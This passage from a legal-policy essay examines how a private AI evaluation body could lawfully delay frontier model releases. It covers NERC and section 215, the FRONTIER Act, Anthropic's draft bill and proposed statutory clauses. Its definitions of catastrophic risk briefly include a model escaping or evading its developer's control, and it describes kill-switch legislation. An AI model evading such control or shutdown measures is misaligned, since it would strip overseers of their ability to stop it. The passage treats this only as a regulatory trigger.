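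If the EU passed a law that let the body decide which models are too dangerous and delay their release for 60 days, the law would probably fail under *Meroni*. ESMA's power to ban short selling would be a weak precedent, because ESMA is an EU agency and the body is private. A narrower law might survive if the EU set the threshold and the body only measured whether a model had crossed it, but the developer would still need to be able to challenge the result in court.

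The existing AI Act offers a safer route. The body could send its cyber test to the Commission, whose AI Office could repeat the test or appoint experts to check it. If the evidence justified a delay, the Commission could restrict the model under Article 93 for 60 days, and its order would bind the member and the non-member equally. But the Commission would have to act quickly, because the committee tested the member's model only a few weeks before launch and the non-member's model was already available to customers.

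## What authority would a body need to restrict releases lawfully?

A body would need a statute under which a federal official approves each hold on a release before it binds a developer. The body could still write the test, run it and recommend the hold. In 2005, Congress gave binding power in roughly this way to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private technical body that writes operating rules for the high-voltage electricity grid. Utilities had been able to ignore those rules for almost forty years.

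### The blackout that ended voluntary standards

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States, to coordinate how they ran their connected networks. Power failed in eight US states and Ontario on 14 August 2003. Up to 50 million people lost electricity, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its operators didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working.

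The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the report of a joint investigation by the two governments, concluded that the blackout had been preventable and that compliance with reliability rules had to become mandatory. CBS News reported that the Ohio utility and others had largely ignored many of the voluntary rules, and that the first of the report's 46 recommendations was mandatory standards with penalties. The task force also wanted changes to NERC's structure and governance, according to its later *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations*.

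Congress responded by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007. NERC could not have given itself this power through a charter amendment or a member vote, because the rules had to bind every company on the grid.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because utilities share one network, which gives each a strong reason to want its neighbours to follow the rules. An AI developer might suffer from the public reaction to a rival's dangerous model, but it also stands to gain customers whenever a rival has to delay a release.

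### How section 215 works

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certify a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the electric grid. The organisation must be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, but give them fair representation in choosing its directors. It must also have fair procedures and divide its costs equitably among electricity users.

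NERC files each proposed standard with FERC. The standard takes effect only if FERC finds it reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves, it must send the standard back for more work. It can't write its own version, but it can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular problem. Every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid must obey an approved standard, whether or not it belongs to NERC.

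FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI statute should adopt the same rule, because a committee of developers may understand hacking tests far better than any official does but should not be trusted to judge whether a test harms its members' rivals.

NERC can penalise a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It then files the penalty and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after the filing. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. After a review, FERC may confirm, change or cancel the penalty. Without a review, the penalty is legally affirmed when the 30 days run out (FERC, 2020).

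Penalties can include limits on a company's activities or operations as well as fines, so NERC's powers come fairly close to a hold order. But copying the 31-day rule for AI would make holds take effect too late. If developers had to submit a model 30 days before release, the longest period in Hassabis's plan, they could release it before the hold took effect even if the body failed it on the first day. An AI statute would need either a longer waiting period before release or a faster decision.

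### Why NERC has had less constitutional trouble than HISA

The timing of government review probably matters most. HISA's Authority can impose a penalty immediately, and the appeals courts have split over whether later review by the FTC is enough to make that lawful. FERC has 30 days to review each NERC penalty before the company has to pay or change anything.

FERC can also order a company to comply, punish it directly, or act against NERC if NERC disobeys an order. NERC therefore can't protect a favoured utility by declining to bring a case.

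FERC has less power over the wording of standards than the FTC now has over the wording of horse-racing rules. FERC may reject any standard it thinks is against the public interest, which the FTC could not do under the original HISA, but FERC has to leave the redrafting to NERC. The Fifth Circuit might accept that, because no standard binds anyone without FERC's approval.

Other features of section 215 look more vulnerable. NERC can open an investigation without asking FERC. A request for review doesn't suspend a penalty unless FERC orders a suspension, and FERC can approve a penalty by doing nothing. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a private nondelegation challenge to the scheme, so the fact that it has lasted is only weak evidence that it is constitutional. Utilities may also have had less reason to sue than horse trainers, since a NERC fine rarely threatens a utility's existence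 and utilities need FERC's approval for many of their prices.

### The authority that each function needs

When the government gives a private body's work legal force, the body can have only what the Congressional Research Service calls "an advisory role". That limit doesn't apply to decisions that developers have agreed to accept.

The table gives the least authority that would probably be enough under federal law.

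| Function | If developers agree to it | If it binds every developer | Who must make the binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish tests | A charter that covers testing | A statute, or a regulation under one, that adopts a fixed edition | Congress or the agency |
| Accredit auditors | A charter that covers accreditation | A statute that requires audits by accredited firms | The agency |
| Demand access to models or records | A contract | A statute | The agency, then a court if the developer refuses |
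| Certify a model | A contract to use the body's mark | A statute that makes the certificate a condition of release | The agency |
| Fine a developer | A contract with a reasonable sum | A statute | A court, or the agency before the fine takes effect |
| Expel a developer | Membership rules | A statute that makes membership compulsory | The agency, before the expulsion takes effect |
| Hold a release | A clear contract that survives antitrust law | A statute | An agency official, before the hold starts |
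| Stop a deployed model | A clear contract that survives antitrust law | A statute with an emergency power | An agency official or a judge |

The third column applies only if a statute mentions the particular function. A law that merely recognised or funded the body would not let an agency enforce the body's holds.

Stopping a deployed model also requires the technical means to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require developers to build the capacity to shut down or slow their models. The Department of Homeland Security, rather than a private body, could then order them to use it, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce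 bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have formally authorised CAISI and provided it with $100 million a year for three years. It would also have required large developers to report serious safety incidents, according to FedScoop. But the draft's main provisions on CAISI gave the centre no power to block a release.

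In July its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, went further with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill they had developed from the same framework. It would make the largest developers hire independent verification organisations, private evaluators like California's IVOs but licensed federally by the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If a developer refused, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million a day, so the evaluator would need no power to punish anyone.

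An evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain unsupervised acts such as a cyberattack, or escaping control.

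The Secretary could then stop the model in two stages.

1. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger was too urgent.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

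The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. After a final order, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington.

Because the Secretary signs everything, the bill largely avoids the private nondelegation problem. It is more vulnerable to a due process challenge. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 might wait until day 40 for a decision about an order that expires on day 45. Until a final order arrived, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The Supreme Court allowed a 90-day wait in the suspended banker's case, but a grand jury's charge supported that suspension.

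The 60-day hold order would need both stages and might not qualify for either. A failing score on a cyber test shows that a model can break into computers, which doesn't by itself establish an imminent danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

The FRONTIER Act would also be the only basis for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, Commerce could not have cited such a risk in its June letter to Anthropic, although it might have given another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's limits on state law target closely related statutes, such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

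The immunity provision deserves more criticism than it has received. It would protect a licensed evaluator from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would take on this work if one missed fault could bankrupt them. But if evaluators were fully immune for carelessness, their main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their licence.

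### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a similar threshold of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result.

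Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models, and only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

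Requiring a judge's order is the most cautious of these designs. It removes nearly every objection about private power and gives the developer a neutral decision-maker at the start. Federal courts can also move quickly, sometimes granting temporary restraining orders within a day. But the judge would probably know little about AI testing, and Commerce would have to prove its case under great time pressure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is also weaker than the agency Amodei had called for, which could have blocked releases itself.

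Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

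None of these proposals appears to have become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

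### Dividing the work between several bodies

The Cato Institute commentary proposes several specialised private evaluation bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluation. The private bodies could test models and recommend fixes. The decision to suspend a deployment would stay with an agency, or would take effect only after an agency promptly reviewed it.

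This design would give each supervising agency some chance of understanding what it signs. But a general-purpose model would probably fall under every body at once. A developer could satisfy the cyber evaluators and then have to wait for the biologists, unless Congress made all the reviews run at the same time. The commentary also calls for a common minimum standard, because developers might try to choose the most lenient body.

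The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would separate the work of defining "safe", building the testing equipment, and evaluating models. Developers could pay for shared equipment, but only neutral money from outside the industry would fund the definitions. The article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other borrowers that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis.

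The constitutional debate tends to overlook security. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and its test results might themselves be national secrets. If so, it would be harder to protect a developer's right to see the evidence against it.

| Design | What private evaluators do | Who can stop a model | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
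| FRONTIER Act | Assess the largest developers and refer urgent dangers | The Commerce Secretary | A hearing, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Assess covered developers and report urgent dangers | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | In court |
| Cato's design | Write tests, evaluate models and recommend repairs | The agency for that type of risk | A designated federal court |

### Does supervision remove the speed?

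Supporters of a private body usually argue that it could keep up with AI better than a government agency. The Cato commentary explains why constitutional law makes that advantage difficult to achieve. If the government supervises the body loosely, the body may use public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision brings back the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

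Securities law moved towards tighter supervision over time. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, wanted stock exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress was disappointed by the exchanges' record, and in 1975 it gave the SEC much more power, including approval or review of more of their rules and disciplinary decisions. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would probably attract close supervision much sooner.

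Most of the body's work would not need an official's approval. It could write new test questions, run them and discuss faults with the developer as quickly as its staff could work. Only a hold on a release would need an official's signature, and an official who received a clear test record could decide within days. Binding standards take longer. Those of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) often take more than a year to develop and approve. Quarterly updates would therefore work only if the regulation fixed the danger level and left the test questions to the body.

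Cato's commentary also suggests fixed deadlines for the agency. These help only if the statute specifies what happens when the agency misses one. The hold could be confirmed automatically, as NERC's penalties are, or it could end. Ending the hold would be much easier to defend in court, but an overworked agency could then allow the release of a dangerous model by missing the deadline. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an official who needs more time sign a single five-day extension.

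Another suggestion is to let developers deploy a model with extra safeguards during an appeal, so that a slower review does less harm.

These replies are persuasive if the agency has people who understand the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that they are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector. Without them, an agency would either approve every recommendation it received or let recommendations pile up. Congress could largely prevent this, but it would have to fund salaries that compete with those at the companies under review.

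Supervision also brings political control, which more funding will not prevent. A President who controls the agency could have an official refuse to put a hold on a friendly company's model, or quickly sign a hold on a critic's.

For that reason Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers an independent board like those that write accounting standards. On the international accounting board, members work full time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Public regulators can veto appointments but nothing else. Such a board would be a good way to protect the tests from politics, but it couldn't impose a binding hold, because someone with public authority would still have to issue the order. Written reasons and court review would make favouritism harder, especially if the law required them for refusals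 as well as holds.

### Clauses that would make the hold order lawful

A workable statute could combine parts of section 215 and the FRONTIER Act. In plain words, its main clauses might read as follows.

1. Scope: This law covers every frontier model that a developer releases or plans to release in the United States, whether or not the developer belongs to the testing body. The developer must submit the model for testing at least 30 days before release.
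2. Criteria: The agency sets by regulation how dangerous a model must be to justify a hold. The body may replace its test questions, but it may not change that level.
3. Agency signature: The body may recommend a hold and must send its test record to the agency and the developer. No hold binds anyone until an authorised agency official has considered the record and signed an order. The official may refuse, shorten or narrow the hold, and must give written reasons for any decision.
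4. Deadline: The body must send its recommendation at least ten days before the waiting period ends. The developer has three days to reply, and the official has five days to decide. The official may extend that time once, by five days. If no decision arrives, the developer may release the model on its planned date. A hold lasts no more than 60 days, and only the official may renew it, on new findings.
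5. Interim safeguards: During a hold, the developer may release the model without its dangerous functions, or to approved security researchers, if the official agrees that this controls the danger. If the public can already use the model or the danger can't wait, the official may sign before the developer replies.
6. Appeal: The developer may demand a hearing before a different official, who must decide within 14 days. The agency has to justify the hold. The developer may ask the federal court in Washington to suspend the order at any time.
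7. Independence: Nobody with a financial interest in a frontier developer may sit on the body's board or vote on a model. The agency may remove a director who breaks this rule.
8. Funding: Covered developers pay an annual fee that the agency sets according to their revenue. No payment may depend on a test result. Congress pays for the work of setting the danger level.
9. Antitrust immunity: Nobody breaks federal or state antitrust law by honestly testing a model under this law, recommending a hold or obeying a signed order. The immunity doesn't cover rigged tests, boycotts or private agreements to delay a model.

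The ten-day rule in the deadline clause prevents the body from extending the wait by its own vote. Congress imposes the 30-day wait on everyone, and any further delay requires an official's signature.

The criteria would be the hardest clause to agree on. The FRONTIER Act's threshold protects developers from speculative orders, but it may not be met in time to stop a model that has only failed a test. A lower threshold would cover the model in the hypothetical case but would lead to more mistaken holds. Congress could reasonably choose either, though a lower threshold is easier to defend if holds are short and the developer can release a safer version in the meantime.

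The funding clause doesn't fully meet the Council on Foreign Relations' objection, since fees still come from the industry. But a developer can't threaten to withhold a compulsory fee after a bad result, and public money would pay for the most sensitive work. The Council also warns that board members can develop new interests after their appointment, so the independence rule should apply throughout their terms.

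The antitrust clause is much narrower than the Banks–Schiff bill. Developers would not need to agree on a delay among themselves, because the government's order would require it. They could share test results with the body without deciding anything about each other's launches.

Under these clauses, the body might not need to amend its charter, because recommending a delay is probably incidental to testing. It would still be sensible to add recommending delays as an express purpose before applying for certification, so that a member couldn't dispute the body's authority to do so during an urgent case.

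In the first version of the hypothetical case, the member submits its model 30 days before launch. Independent experts evaluate it in place of the committee of rivals, fail it and send their record to the agency. The official signs the hold five days later. If the developer demands a hearing that day, it gets a decision while at least 46 days of the hold remain, so winning could still shorten the hold.

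Customers can already use the non-member's model through a preview, so the official could sign the order first and hear the developer afterwards. The order would bind the developer because Congress had required it to obey, even though the developer had never agreed to anything.
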